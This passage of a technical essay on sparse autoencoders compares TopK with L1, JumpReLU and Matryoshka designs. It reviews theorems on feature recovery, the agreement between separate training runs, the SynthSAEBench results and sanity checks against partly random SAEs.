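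The main score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. For a supervised vision model on ImageNet with k = 32, the average score rose from 0.346 to 0.474 with the first penalty and to 0.414 with the second. Explained variance was 0.776 without a penalty, 0.780 with the first and 0.800 with the second. The gains were much smaller for another model, SigLIP2. In the same setting, the first penalty raised its score from 0.586 to 0.594. An L1 penalty that also covered the selected latents damaged reconstruction much more, and its best score was lower.

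The penalties also made the SAE less sensitive to changes in k after training. Keeping more latents than the training k increased the error of an ordinary TopK SAE, but had almost no effect with either penalty. The ratio penalty also reduced the error when fewer latents were kept.

Adding a penalty to TopK brings back some of the tuning. Jacquier and colleagues searched for a separate λ for each combination of model, dataset, k and penalty, and introduced the penalty only after ten epochs. They also had to exempt latents that no input in the batch had selected. Without that exemption, the number of dead latents in one setting rose from 40 to 2,514. The search is still easier than for a ReLU SAE, because k sets the maximum number of active latents and a broad range of λ values improved the scores. If the results carry over to language models, dropping the penalty altogether was convenient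 but probably not the best choice for interpretability.

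## What has been proved about training

Convenience can explain why researchers chose TopK, but not whether training finds the true features. The classical theorems didn't settle this either, because most dealt with encoders that already had the true dictionary or with algorithms other than SAE training. Since 2025, several groups have proved results about the SAE objective itself. They show that the true dictionary can minimise the loss when features almost never occur together, but that training can also stall at solutions that mix features. One group has proved that training reaches the true features, but its algorithm doesn't use TopK.

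### When features rarely occur together

Cui, Zhang and colleagues ask in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) whether the true dictionary minimises the training loss. In their model, each feature is independently absent with probability S and has a positive strength otherwise. The SAE has tied weights, no offsets and a ReLU or TopK activation, and it is trained on squared error with no L1 penalty.

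They first consider directions arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of superposition. They conclude that the true dictionary then minimises the loss, but that the codes can still be wrong. In one example, features of strength 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The last two nearly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the code is 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This code reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the second latent has a fifth of the right value and the third is 0 instead of 0.8. No encoder could do better from this activation alone, because features of strength 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation.

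These errors disappear as S approaches 1, because nearly every nonempty input then contains a single feature. If no two directions have a positive cosine, every other latent has a pre-activation of zero or less, which a ReLU sets to zero. The true dictionary then produces the right code and reconstructs the input exactly. Cui and colleagues also state that this solution is unique, up to order, when there are as many latents as features.

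The condition on cosines is restrictive because, in d dimensions, at most 2d directions can have pairwise cosines that are all zero or negative. For GPT-2 small, the limit is 1,536 directions, far fewer than the 32,768 latents in the main OpenAI comparison.

Leaving out the penalty also causes a problem for ReLU. For any number u,

$$\max(u, 0) - \max(-u, 0) = u,$$

so two latents with opposite atoms reproduce an input's component along their shared axis exactly. One such pair per dimension reconstructs any data perfectly, whichever way the perpendicular axes point.

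Suppose four features point along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). They meet the condition on cosines, but turning all four atoms by 45 degrees still gives zero error with ReLU. The uniqueness theorem, as stated, therefore fails for ReLU without a penalty. (The closed-form result has a similar problem. With three features 120 degrees apart and a fourth latent available, two opposite pairs reconstruct better than the true directions.)

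TopK with k = 1 rules out the rotated dictionary, because an input along (1, 0) activates two rotated latents equally, and keeping only one loses half the input's squared length. An L1 penalty also rules it out, because the two latents' values add up to √2 times the value of the single true latent. So some pressure towards sparsity is needed to single out the true features, but in this example either kind works.

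Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a wider family of designs. The encoder and decoder can differ, and the sparsity rule can be anything that either keeps a pre-activation or sets it to zero, which covers ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK. They approximate the loss by counting only inputs with one active feature:

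$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \sum_j M_j\, \|v_j - W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}\, v_j)\|_2^2.$$

The weight $M_j$ is larger for features that often occur alone and are strong when they do.

If each feature is active with probability at most 1/n, the approximation is off by at most n²(1 − S)² times the largest squared error on any input. With an average of one active feature per input, this bound equals that largest error, so it is almost uninformative. With an average of 0.1, it falls to 1% of that error. The bound also requires features to be roughly independent, because two features that always occur together would drop out of the approximate loss entirely.

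Tang and colleagues then bound the approximate loss of the true dictionary by $n^2M^2\sum_j M_j$, where n is the number of features and M is the largest cosine between any two of them. An SAE that always outputs zero has a loss of $\sum_j M_j$. With 1,000 features and a largest cosine of 0.05, the bound is 2,500 times that loss, so it is informative only when overlaps are tiny.

It's easy to do better with TopK when k = 1. A feature that occurs alone gives its own latent a response of 1 and every other latent a smaller one, so TopK keeps the right latent and the error is zero. Plain ReLU lets every positive overlap through, but a JumpReLU threshold can also block the overlaps if feature strengths don't vary too much. When the largest cosine between features is 0.05, strengths can vary by up to a factor of 20. With only one feature per input, the task is also closer to clustering inputs than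 to separating mixed features.

### Where training can stall

These results describe where the minimum lies, but training might not reach it. Tang and colleagues show that, as long as each feature keeps activating the same latents, minimizing the approximate loss over the decoder is a least-squares problem when the encoder is fixed, and the loss is also convex in the encoder's weights when the decoder is fixed. They call this structure piecewise biconvex. Training can still settle into the wrong pattern of activations.

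Their example uses TopK with k = 1 and two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One latent has encoder weights (1, 1) and the atom (½, ½), and the other is dead. The working latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), for a squared error of ½ each. The gradient is zero, although giving each feature its own latent would remove the error. Turning the working latent's encoder and atom together towards one of the features doesn't change the total error.

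More generally, they prove that such a point exists for every achievable pattern in which the latents divide the features among themselves and at least one latent covers several. These points are partial minima, meaning that changing only the encoder (within the pattern) or only the decoder can't reduce the loss, though changing both at once sometimes can. The theorem therefore shows where training may stall, but not how often it does.

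This helps explain why the auxiliary loss and periodic resets are useful. Tang and colleagues tested resets on an SAE with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Resetting latents after 5,000 of the 30,000 steps gave a lower final loss.

The theory also applies to absorption. For example, a latent for dogs might respond to every breed except border collies, which have a latent of their own. The theorem shows that if an SAE can assign one latent to all the breeds, it can also split one breed off in this way. It doesn't show that training is more likely to produce the split.

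The theory treats ReLU and TopK alike, but Tang and colleagues found a large gap between them in experiments. They embedded 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. TopK matched 84.9% of the features with a similarity above 0.95, while ReLU and JumpReLU matched none. I'd be cautious about this comparison because both baselines had barely learned anything. Their average best match was 0.205 for ReLU and 0.237 for JumpReLU, while 16,000 random unit-length directions would score about 0.15. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched L0 on synthetic data, JumpReLU was about as good as BatchTopK. Tang and colleagues' experiment also falls outside the range of the approximation, because each feature was active on about 1% of inputs, which means an average of ten active features per input.

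### An algorithm that provably recovers features

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training algorithm recovers the true features. The proof assumes that the data are sparse sums of feature directions with non-negative strengths, and it allows more features than dimensions.

They first ask whether the data determine the features at all. The features' order and length are always ambiguous, and one feature might also split into several that together play the same role. They call a set of features identifiable if every other way of factoring the data gives nearly the same directions or splits them more finely.

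The bias adaptation algorithm gives each latent a target for how often it should fire across inputs. Gradient descent trains the weights on reconstruction error, while a separate rule sets the offsets. The rule lowers a latent's offset if the latent fires more often than its target, and raises it if the latent almost never fires. TopK instead fixes how many latents fire on each input.

A rough calculation shows why rare firing helps. Suppose a feature occurs in 1% of inputs, and a latent's pre-activations follow a bell curve, with the offset set so that the latent fires on the top 1%. If the latent is unrelated to the feature, 1% of the inputs that activate it contain the feature. If the latent is slightly aligned with the feature, enough to raise its pre-activation by two standard deviations when the feature is present, that share rises to about 27%. Training pulls the latent towards the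 inputs on which it fires, so it becomes more aligned and the share rises again.

The proof assumes an SAE wide enough that some latents are usefully aligned with each feature at the start. It shows that pre-activations are approximately Gaussian, then tracks the alignment step by step until it converges. Gradient descent can therefore find the true dictionary, under the conditions of the model and for an algorithm with a single target frequency. The proof doesn't cover TopK, where each latent's activation depends on all the others, which probably makes a similar proof harder.

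For language models, Chen and colleagues use a version with ten groups of latents, whose target activation frequencies range from 10% of inputs down to 0.1%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this version reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and much better than L1. TopK was only a baseline here, so the theorem can't explain TopK's performance.

### What an L1 optimum has to look like

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies what any optimal solution to the L1 problem must look like, without assuming anything about how the data arose. Its version of the problem has no encoder, so training can choose any non-negative code for each input, along with the atoms and an offset, to minimise the usual squared error plus an L1 penalty. The atoms have unit length, but an equivalent version lets their lengths vary and multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its atom.

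The idea of the proof is that no small change to an optimal solution can lower the loss. Take two latents whose atoms have a cosine of c, and mix a little of the second into the first:

$$z_1' = z_1 + \varepsilon\,(z_2 - q), \qquad w_2' = w_2 - \varepsilon\, w_1.$$

With a matching change to the offset, the reconstruction stays exactly the same. If m is the average value of latent 2, the penalty changes in proportion to ε((1 − c)m − q). The number q can take any value that keeps latent 1 from going negative. At an optimum, neither a positive nor a negative ε can reduce the penalty, which requires

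$$z_2^{low} \le (1-c)\,m \le z_2^{high},$$

where the two limits are the smallest and largest values that latent 2 takes while latent 1 is off. Dorrell's full condition covers all the latents at once.

Suppose latent 1 stands for dogs and latent 2 for border collies, and latent 2 fires only when latent 1 does. Both limits are zero, so the condition fails unless the two atoms are identical. The L1 penalty can fall if the dog latent fires more weakly on border collies and the border collie atom takes over part of the dog direction. This can continue until the dog latent turns off on some border collies, which is absorption. So if one feature occurs only alongside another, the true code isn't an optimum of the L1 problem.

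The mixing step doesn't change TopK's loss, because it leaves the same latents active and the reconstruction unchanged, and TopK doesn't penalise the latents' values. If training can set the codes freely, the loss therefore doesn't favour the true atoms over slightly mixed ones. Full absorption may even lower the loss, since turning off the dog latent frees one of the k places for another latent. Dorrell sets the effects of TopK aside, so his theorem doesn't cover this comparison.

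He also shows that the L1 problem has an equivalent convex form if the dictionary is wide enough, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. This requires N(N + 1)/2 latents for N inputs, or about 500 billion for a million activations. A dictionary that wide gives every direction in the data its own latent, so removing poor local minima doesn't guarantee useful features.

Real SAEs satisfied Dorrell's conditions on the data they were trained on, but failed them more and more as the data became less similar to the training set. An SAE's features may partly reflect its training set, even when training reaches a good optimum.

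### Whether separate runs agree

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can check whether two training runs find the same features. Two runs can agree and both be wrong, but if they disagree and there is a unique true dictionary, at least one of them missed it.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that TopK dictionaries agree well with each other. They pair the atoms of two dictionaries to maximise the total absolute cosine similarity, then average it over the pairs. TopK SAEs trained on language model activations scored about 0.80. Agreement depended on how often a feature occurs, and dictionaries that matched better also had latents with more similar explanations.

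Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Song and colleagues cite a feature overlap as low as 30%. According to Chen and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose also found TopK more sensitive to the random starting point than L1.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a high average can include many poor matches. If 70% of atoms have a match at 0.95 and the other 30% have one at 0.45, the average is 0.80. Chen and colleagues instead counted matches above a threshold across three runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 66,000 latents. TopK had the fewest, and L1 had the most in three of four comparisons. They looked only at roughly the top 200 or top 33 latents, ranked by how strongly or selectively the latents fired. Delisle and Tan likewise found poor agreement among TopK's 50 most important latents in some models. So a TopK dictionary can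 be fairly stable on average but unstable among the latents researchers are most likely to study.

Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that TopK should be consistent. It relies on the spark condition, which requires that different codes with at most k active latents always produce different activations. By a known theorem, two dictionaries that meet this condition must be the same, up to order and scale, if both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of inputs using k latents per input. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training encourages all of these conditions, because it enforces the limit of k, reduces reconstruction error, and pushes the encoder to return the original code when given a decoded one. That last property would imply the spark condition.

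However, the encoder can't have that property for every code if the SAE has more latents than dimensions and k is at least two, by the rank argument behind the amortisation gap. Almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition when 2k is no larger than the number of dimensions. Perfect reconstruction is harder to meet, and no SAE achieves it on a language model. Any design that reconstructed perfectly with k latents would qualify, whether or not it used TopK.

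The theorem's guarantee also calls for a huge number of inputs,

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2.$$

For Song and colleagues' toy experiment, with 16 features and k = 3, the theorem requires 940,800 inputs, but they used 50,000. For 32,768 latents and k = 32, it requires more than 10²¹⁹. Fewer inputs may well be enough in practice, but then the theorem doesn't explain the result.

In that toy experiment, TopK's match with the true features was 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. By a rough estimate, two random dictionaries of 16 atoms in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAE had found almost nothing. The experiment shows that TopK works when it is given the correct k and there is no noise, but a baseline this close to chance is weak evidence about L1 in general.

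### The same dictionary with different codes

Even if two runs find the same dictionary, they can encode the same input differently. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary that allows two codes for the same inputs. For example, with k = 2, a dictionary could have four atoms in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), and the unit-length versions of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The input (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms, each with a value of 1. It is also the sum of the other two, each with a value of about 0.745. Both codes have zero error and two active latents, with no latents in common.

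The theorem shows only that this can happen. Nelson and colleagues' construction puts every atom in a space of only k dimensions, and the alternative encoder can be any continuous function, so training might never find it. As in Delisle and Tan's example, an L1 penalty would break the tie, because the values add up to 2 in one code and about 1.49 in the other. This may partly explain why L1 SAEs are more consistent from run to run, but the code with the lower penalty isn't necessarily the true one.

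To rule out such ties, Nelson and colleagues use the restricted isometry property, which requires every sparse code to keep roughly the same length after decoding:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|_2^2 \le \|W_{dec}\,z\|_2^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|_2^2.$$

Checking this condition for every possible support isn't feasible, so the paper defines an approximate version that covers only the supports the SAE actually uses. In this version, the inequality must hold for every code built from the latents active on either of two randomly drawn inputs.

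They look at two supports together because the difference between two codes can involve any latent active in either. If both codes reconstruct an input to within a distance ε, their decoded versions are at most 2ε apart. When the inequality covers their difference, the codes themselves are at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

apart, provided that δ is below 1.

This is much more realistic than the coherence bound, which fails above k = 14 for GPT-2 small's dictionary. With k = 40, two supports together contain up to 80 atoms. In 768 dimensions, 80 random atoms would typically multiply squared lengths by between about 0.46 and 1.75, which gives a δ of about 0.75.

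Nelson and colleagues then prove that two SAEs must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if both satisfy the approximate property and have low enough error on every input. The proof compares the k-dimensional subspaces that the supports span. Low error forces each support's subspace in one SAE to nearly match that of a support in the other. If two supports share exactly one atom, their subspaces meet along that atom's line. The matching subspaces in the other SAE must meet along nearly the same line, which identifies the corresponding atom. Repeating this for every atom matches the whole dictionary.

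The theorem requires inputs varied enough to fill out each subspace. While checking the proof in Lean, a formal verification system, Nelson and colleagues found that their original version of this assumption was too weak, and they replaced it. The theorem also requires that, for every atom, some pair of supports has only that atom in common. If the dog atom is active whenever the border collie atom is, any two supports that share the border collie atom also share the dog atom. The theorem therefore does not cover the nested features that cause trouble for L1.

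Real SAEs are also far from meeting the limit on error. For unit-length inputs and k = 40, the formula limits the error to about 0.7% of the input's length, even if δ is zero. Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to about 41% of the input's length. Low overlap between atoms may still make codes more stable, but the theorem can't guarantee it at this level of error.

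They tested three changes to TopK. AbsTopK allows negative values. A design they call iSAE adds a penalty on overlap among atoms that are likely to be active together. Another, iSAE-ME, also replaces the single encoding step with five. All had 4,096 latents and k = 40 on Pythia-160M:

| Design | Squared error | Overlap among atoms | Dictionary similarity | Support overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
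| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Support overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in either. A value of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical input are the same in both runs. TopK's dictionary similarity, which compares atoms, is close to the 0.80 that Song and colleagues found. Nelson and colleagues add that the codes are much less stable than one would expect from the dictionary similarity.

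Random atoms would score about 0.10 on the overlap measure, so TopK's atoms overlap considerably more than they would by chance. The penalty reduces the overlap almost to the random level, but makes the codes less stable than with AbsTopK alone. The five-step encoder has the lowest error and the least stable codes, although the theorem's bound tightens as error falls. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the remaining obstacle. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, iSAE did have the most stable codes, with a support overlap of 0.585 compared with 0.519 for TopK.

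They also ran a greedy solver on the learned dictionaries to see whether a better coding method would give more consistent results between runs. For TopK on Pythia-160M, the results were less consistent, with an overlap of 0.350. On synthetic data, the five-step encoder made both dictionary and codes almost perfectly stable, while TopK had a dictionary similarity of only 0.606. However, the synthetic features could be negative, which put TopK at a disadvantage because it needed two latents for each feature.

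### Whether any theorem ranks TopK first

None of these six works proves that TopK finds truer features than L1 or JumpReLU. The theorems by Cui and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues cover several sparsity rules at once. Chen and colleagues prove recovery for a different algorithm, and Dorrell describes the optima of L1 without comparing them with TopK's. The arguments by Song and colleagues and by Nelson and colleagues apply to any encoder with at most k active latents. The earlier argument about the best possible TopK and ReLU SAEs comes closest to a ranking, but it concerns only reconstruction error.

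The small examples also suggest that no single ranking would hold for all data. When features occur one at a time and overlap, TopK with k = 1 gives the right code and plain ReLU doesn't. When two codes fit an input equally well, only L1 favors one over the other. When one feature occurs only with another, L1 pushes the solution away from the true code, while TopK's loss is the same for the true atoms and slightly mixed ones. A theorem ranking the rules would therefore have to specify how often features occur together, how much their strengths vary and how many are active on each input, and then compare the solutions that training reaches at the same average L0.

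## Whether better scores mean truer features

Since no theorem ranks the sparsity rules, the best evidence comes from experiments on synthetic activations, where researchers know every true feature. Two groups tested SAEs on the same synthetic dataset in 2026 and got nearly opposite rankings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built the dataset, found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ranked TopK first and Matryoshka last in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

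The conflict probably comes more from how the SAEs were trained than from their sparsity rules. Scores on real activations can't resolve it, because scrambling an SAE's dictionary hardly changes some of them.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, as a minimum test. Its activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, so an SAE that fails on them has little hope on a language model. Each activation takes four steps to generate:

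1. Draw a random number for each of the 16,384 features, with weak correlations between features.
2. Turn on every feature whose number exceeds its own threshold. The thresholds make the commonest feature active on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%.
3. Apply a hierarchy. Two-thirds of the features form 128 trees, and a feature in a tree stays on only if its parent is on. If several siblings are on, keep one at random.
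4. Give each remaining feature a random strength, scaled by its parent's strength if it has one, and add up the directions.

On average, a feature's absolute cosine with its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much.

They scored SAEs against the true features in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs latents with features one to one and averages the absolute cosine between each atom and its feature. The F1 score measures how well a latent detects its closest feature. At matched L0, the designs ranked as follows:

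| Design | Reconstruction | Match with true features |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | Best | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Middling | Middling |
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best |
| ReLU with L1 | Poor | Poor |

MCC compares directions and F1 only counts whether a latent fires, so neither depends on how large the latent's value is. The L1 SAEs' poor scores therefore can't come from understated values alone. If shrinkage caused them, it must have done so during training, by worsening the learned directions or the choice of which latents fire.

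No SAE came close to a perfect F1, with the best Matryoshka SAEs reaching about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained supervised classifiers on the true labels for the 4,096 most common features, and these averaged 0.974. Each classifier is a linear map followed by a threshold, which is also how a JumpReLU encoder decides whether a latent fires. So at least on this dataset, a one-pass encoder could detect the features very well with the right weights, but the SAEs didn't learn those weights.

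Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made the task harder by giving the SAEs 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they assume that real SAEs are always too small for the model being described. A narrow SAE can lower its error by mixing several features into one latent. They regard this mixing as the problem to solve, but their choice of size means the ranking applies to narrow SAEs.

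Matryoshka kept its lead with different feature correlations and frequencies and with deeper trees, except that L1's atoms matched the features better when feature strengths varied widely. None of these tests removed the trees altogether. Matryoshka training suits data in which general features contain specific ones, so its lead could be smaller on data without a hierarchy.

### Better reconstruction from Matching Pursuit

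A Matching Pursuit SAE replaces TopK's single ranking with k rounds. Each round picks the latent whose atom has the largest inner product with what is left of the input, then subtracts that latent's contribution:

$$l_t = \arg\max_i \; w_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{l_t} \cdot r_t)\, w_{l_t}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the atom of latent i and $r_0$ is the input. The design has no separate encoder, and the subtraction provides explaining away, which TopK lacks. If TopK succeeded because it approximates a solution to the sparse coding problem, this more accurate procedure should find better features.

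Matching Pursuit reconstructed better but found worse features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, keeping 16,384 features and an L0 of 25. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance even though its MCC and F1 fell, while every other design explained less.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the 4,096 atoms point in random directions unrelated to the features. In 1,536 dimensions, the best atom in each round typically removes about 0.8% of the remaining squared length, so 25 rounds account for about 18% of the input's squared length. In 256 dimensions, each round removes about 4.8%, and 25 rounds account for about 71%. With enough overlap, greedy subtraction can rebuild a good part of any input from almost any dictionary. In the earlier three-atom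 example, it nearly rebuilt the input even though it started with a feature that was absent.

This result counts against the view that TopK succeeds because it takes the right step for sparse coding. With a better step, an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well even when its atoms are poor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may be why simple linear encoders are so hard to beat. But Matching Pursuit is greedy and never revises its earlier choices, so other solvers may behave differently. In the tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues with 100 features, a classical method that computed its codes with FISTA learned much better atoms than any SAE.

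### A toy test that TopK wins

SynthSAEBench's own comparison doesn't include an ordinary TopK SAE. Korznikov and colleagues did include one, and they started with a simpler dataset of 3,200 features pointing in random directions in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy or correlations. In one version, each feature is active on 0.625% of inputs, so an input has 20 active features on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both matched the data.

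TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only three of them, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three designs explained about two-thirds of the variance. In another version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

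The result counts against the view that TopK's assumptions fit the data. Features in this dataset are active independently, so the number of active features per input varies, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and roughly 44% of inputs have more than 20. TopK did far better than BatchTopK even though only BatchTopK allows for this variation. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit makes it harder for training to find other ways of reconstructing the data. If so, fixing the number of active features would help even though the true number varies. They didn't test this idea, for example by gradually loosening the limit.

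TopK may also have found the features without choosing them correctly on most inputs. By the same rough arithmetic as in the earlier random-atom examples, an encoder that is the transpose of the true dictionary would select only about seven of the 20 active features here, because so many directions overlap in 100 dimensions. A trained encoder may well do better, but the result suggests that an SAE can learn the right atoms from codes that are often wrong, provided the errors average out over many inputs.

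### Two rankings on the same data

Korznikov and colleagues then ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench. They scored each SAE by the mean maximum cosine similarity, which takes the closest match for each feature and lets features share a latent:

| Design | Variance explained, k = 20 | Match, k = 20 | Variance explained, k = 100 | Match, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
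| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The design that ranked first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison ranks last in this table. Every design here except TopK also has a lower MCC than any of the 35 SAEs that Chanin later trained with the benchmark's recommended recipe. Those SAEs scored between 0.56 and 0.79.

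The two scores are calculated differently, which could explain some of the gap between them. MCC averages over the matched pairs, so an SAE with 4,096 latents isn't penalized for the 12,288 features left unmatched. An average over all the features would include them.

The dictionaries probably differed in size as well, though Korznikov and colleagues don't report the width for this run. If they averaged over all 16,384 features, an SAE with 4,096 latents could score only about 0.5, because each latent would have to cover four features, with a cosine of about 0.5 to each. TopK scored well above that, so either its dictionary was larger or the average was over latents. A larger dictionary would have room for more of the rare features, so there would be less pressure to mix features than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built into their test.

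The most likely cause, though, is tuning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on 200 million samples, adjusted JumpReLU's starting threshold and bandwidth to suit the data, and gave Matryoshka its own auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their toy dataset, where a typical activation has a length of about 5, compared with 28 in SynthSAEBench. Unless they rescaled the inputs, a threshold or learning rate that suits one dataset may not suit the other. They also don't report how long they trained, so readers can't tell whether the weaker designs had converged.

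BatchTopK's poor reconstruction also suggests a problem with the comparison. At k = 20, it left 20.1% of the variance unexplained, nearly twice TopK's 10.3%. On real activations, BatchTopK usually reconstructs slightly better than TopK, and it is hard to see why synthetic data should reverse this so strongly. Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which TopK recovered most features and the baselines none, may have a similar problem.

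If tuning is the cause, the result supports the view that TopK won on convenience, but convenience would then be more than a practical advantage because it would affect the features themselves. TopK found many of them with settings borrowed from another dataset, while its rivals seem to have needed more careful tuning. The obvious test is to train ordinary TopK with SynthSAEBench's standard recipe and the other designs with the recipe from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

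TopK's score of 0.825 at k = 100 also needs some caution. An average SynthSAEBench input has only 34 active features, so if 100 latents fire and each stands for one feature, at most about a third of them can be right. The atoms were better at k = 100 than at k = 20, but the codes must have included many latents that should not have fired. Chanin similarly found that MCC stays high as L0 rises, while F1 peaks and then declines.

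### Atoms that match but don't fire

Even when an atom matches a feature, the latent may not fire when the feature is present. Bal tested this in the toy model where TopK, with k = 4, closely matched all 22 well-represented features. Re-optimising the active latent values raised them by 22.5% on average for L1 and lowered them by 0.05% for TopK.

For each feature, Bal took the atom with the highest absolute cosine similarity to it and generated inputs that contained only that feature. Bal then set the matching latent to zero to measure how much the model's output for the feature depended on it. In a reverse test, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent.

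With k = 4, two of the 22 matching latents never fired for their matched features in 500 trials, although their atoms had absolute cosines above 0.999 with those features. Some features form pairs that point in opposite directions, and one atom lies along their shared axis. An absolute cosine counts that atom as a match for both features, but a latent can't be negative, so it fires for one and never for the other. Forcing the latent to a negative value produced the other feature, so the atom worked for steering the model but not for detecting that feature.

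TopK's perfect score therefore depends partly on ignoring the sign of the match. But the test covers only the closest atom. With 128 atoms, another latent may point the right way and fire, and the SAE must reconstruct these inputs somehow.

Bal's figure that up to 77% of recovered features are inert is less solid. It comes from an SAE with k = 13, in which the closest latent for 17 of the 22 features never fired. Only one of those 17 features had a cosine similarity above 0.90 with its closest latent, which is Bal's threshold for recovery. The other 16 were matched too poorly to count as recovered.

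The results also changed substantially when Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control of the arithmetic. In the original runs, raising k from 4 to 13 cut the reconstruction error by a factor of 34 but lowered the share of features recovered from 100% to 11%. In the repeat, the SAE with k = 13 recovered 18 of the 22 features, and three of those were inert. A stable result shouldn't change that much with the numerical procedure.

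Bal looked for latents matching 83 concepts in a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven concepts had a latent whose atom reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired. This shows that the problem can occur in a real model, but seven cases are far too few to estimate how often it does.

### Scores from partly random SAEs

With real activations, researchers can't count the recovered features. Korznikov and colleagues instead asked how much the usual scores fall when part of an SAE isn't allowed to learn. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted ones:

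- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting atoms, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder may adjust its atoms, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

These are the average results over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 latents:

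| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for one with a soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned real features.

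They also say the restricted SAEs match the fully trained ones, which overstates the results. Across two language models, three layers and two designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of sparse probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing.

The restricted SAEs are also less random than you would expect from their names, because at least half of each network is still trained. The random directions in the table's frozen decoder were sampled from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they carried some information about the data. Without the matched covariance, the frozen-decoder SAE explained only 43% of the variance.

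The soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any atom can line up with a given feature is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. But an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. If four such atoms fire together at equal strength, the parts from their random starting directions partly average out, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with the feature. Groups of latents could therefore represent a feature fairly well even though no single atom does, which would still be a problem for researchers who label latents one at a time.

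Frozen TopK SAEs were also competitive with trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success in the toy test was an artefact of the simple setup, but this doesn't follow from the frozen baselines. If the scores don't measure whether an SAE has found the true features, they also can't show that TopK found no more of them than its rivals. TopK also kept its lead on SynthSAEBench, which is much more complex than the toy test.

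### Which benchmark scores hold up

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin used more extreme controls, including an SAE with entirely random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as a public Gemma Scope SAE. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE on sparse probing with five latents (0.744 against 0.858), automated interpretability (0.694 against 0.790) and RAVEL (0.291 against 0.697). Even so, the random SAE's probing accuracy of 0.744 could easily be mistaken for a weak but meaningful result.

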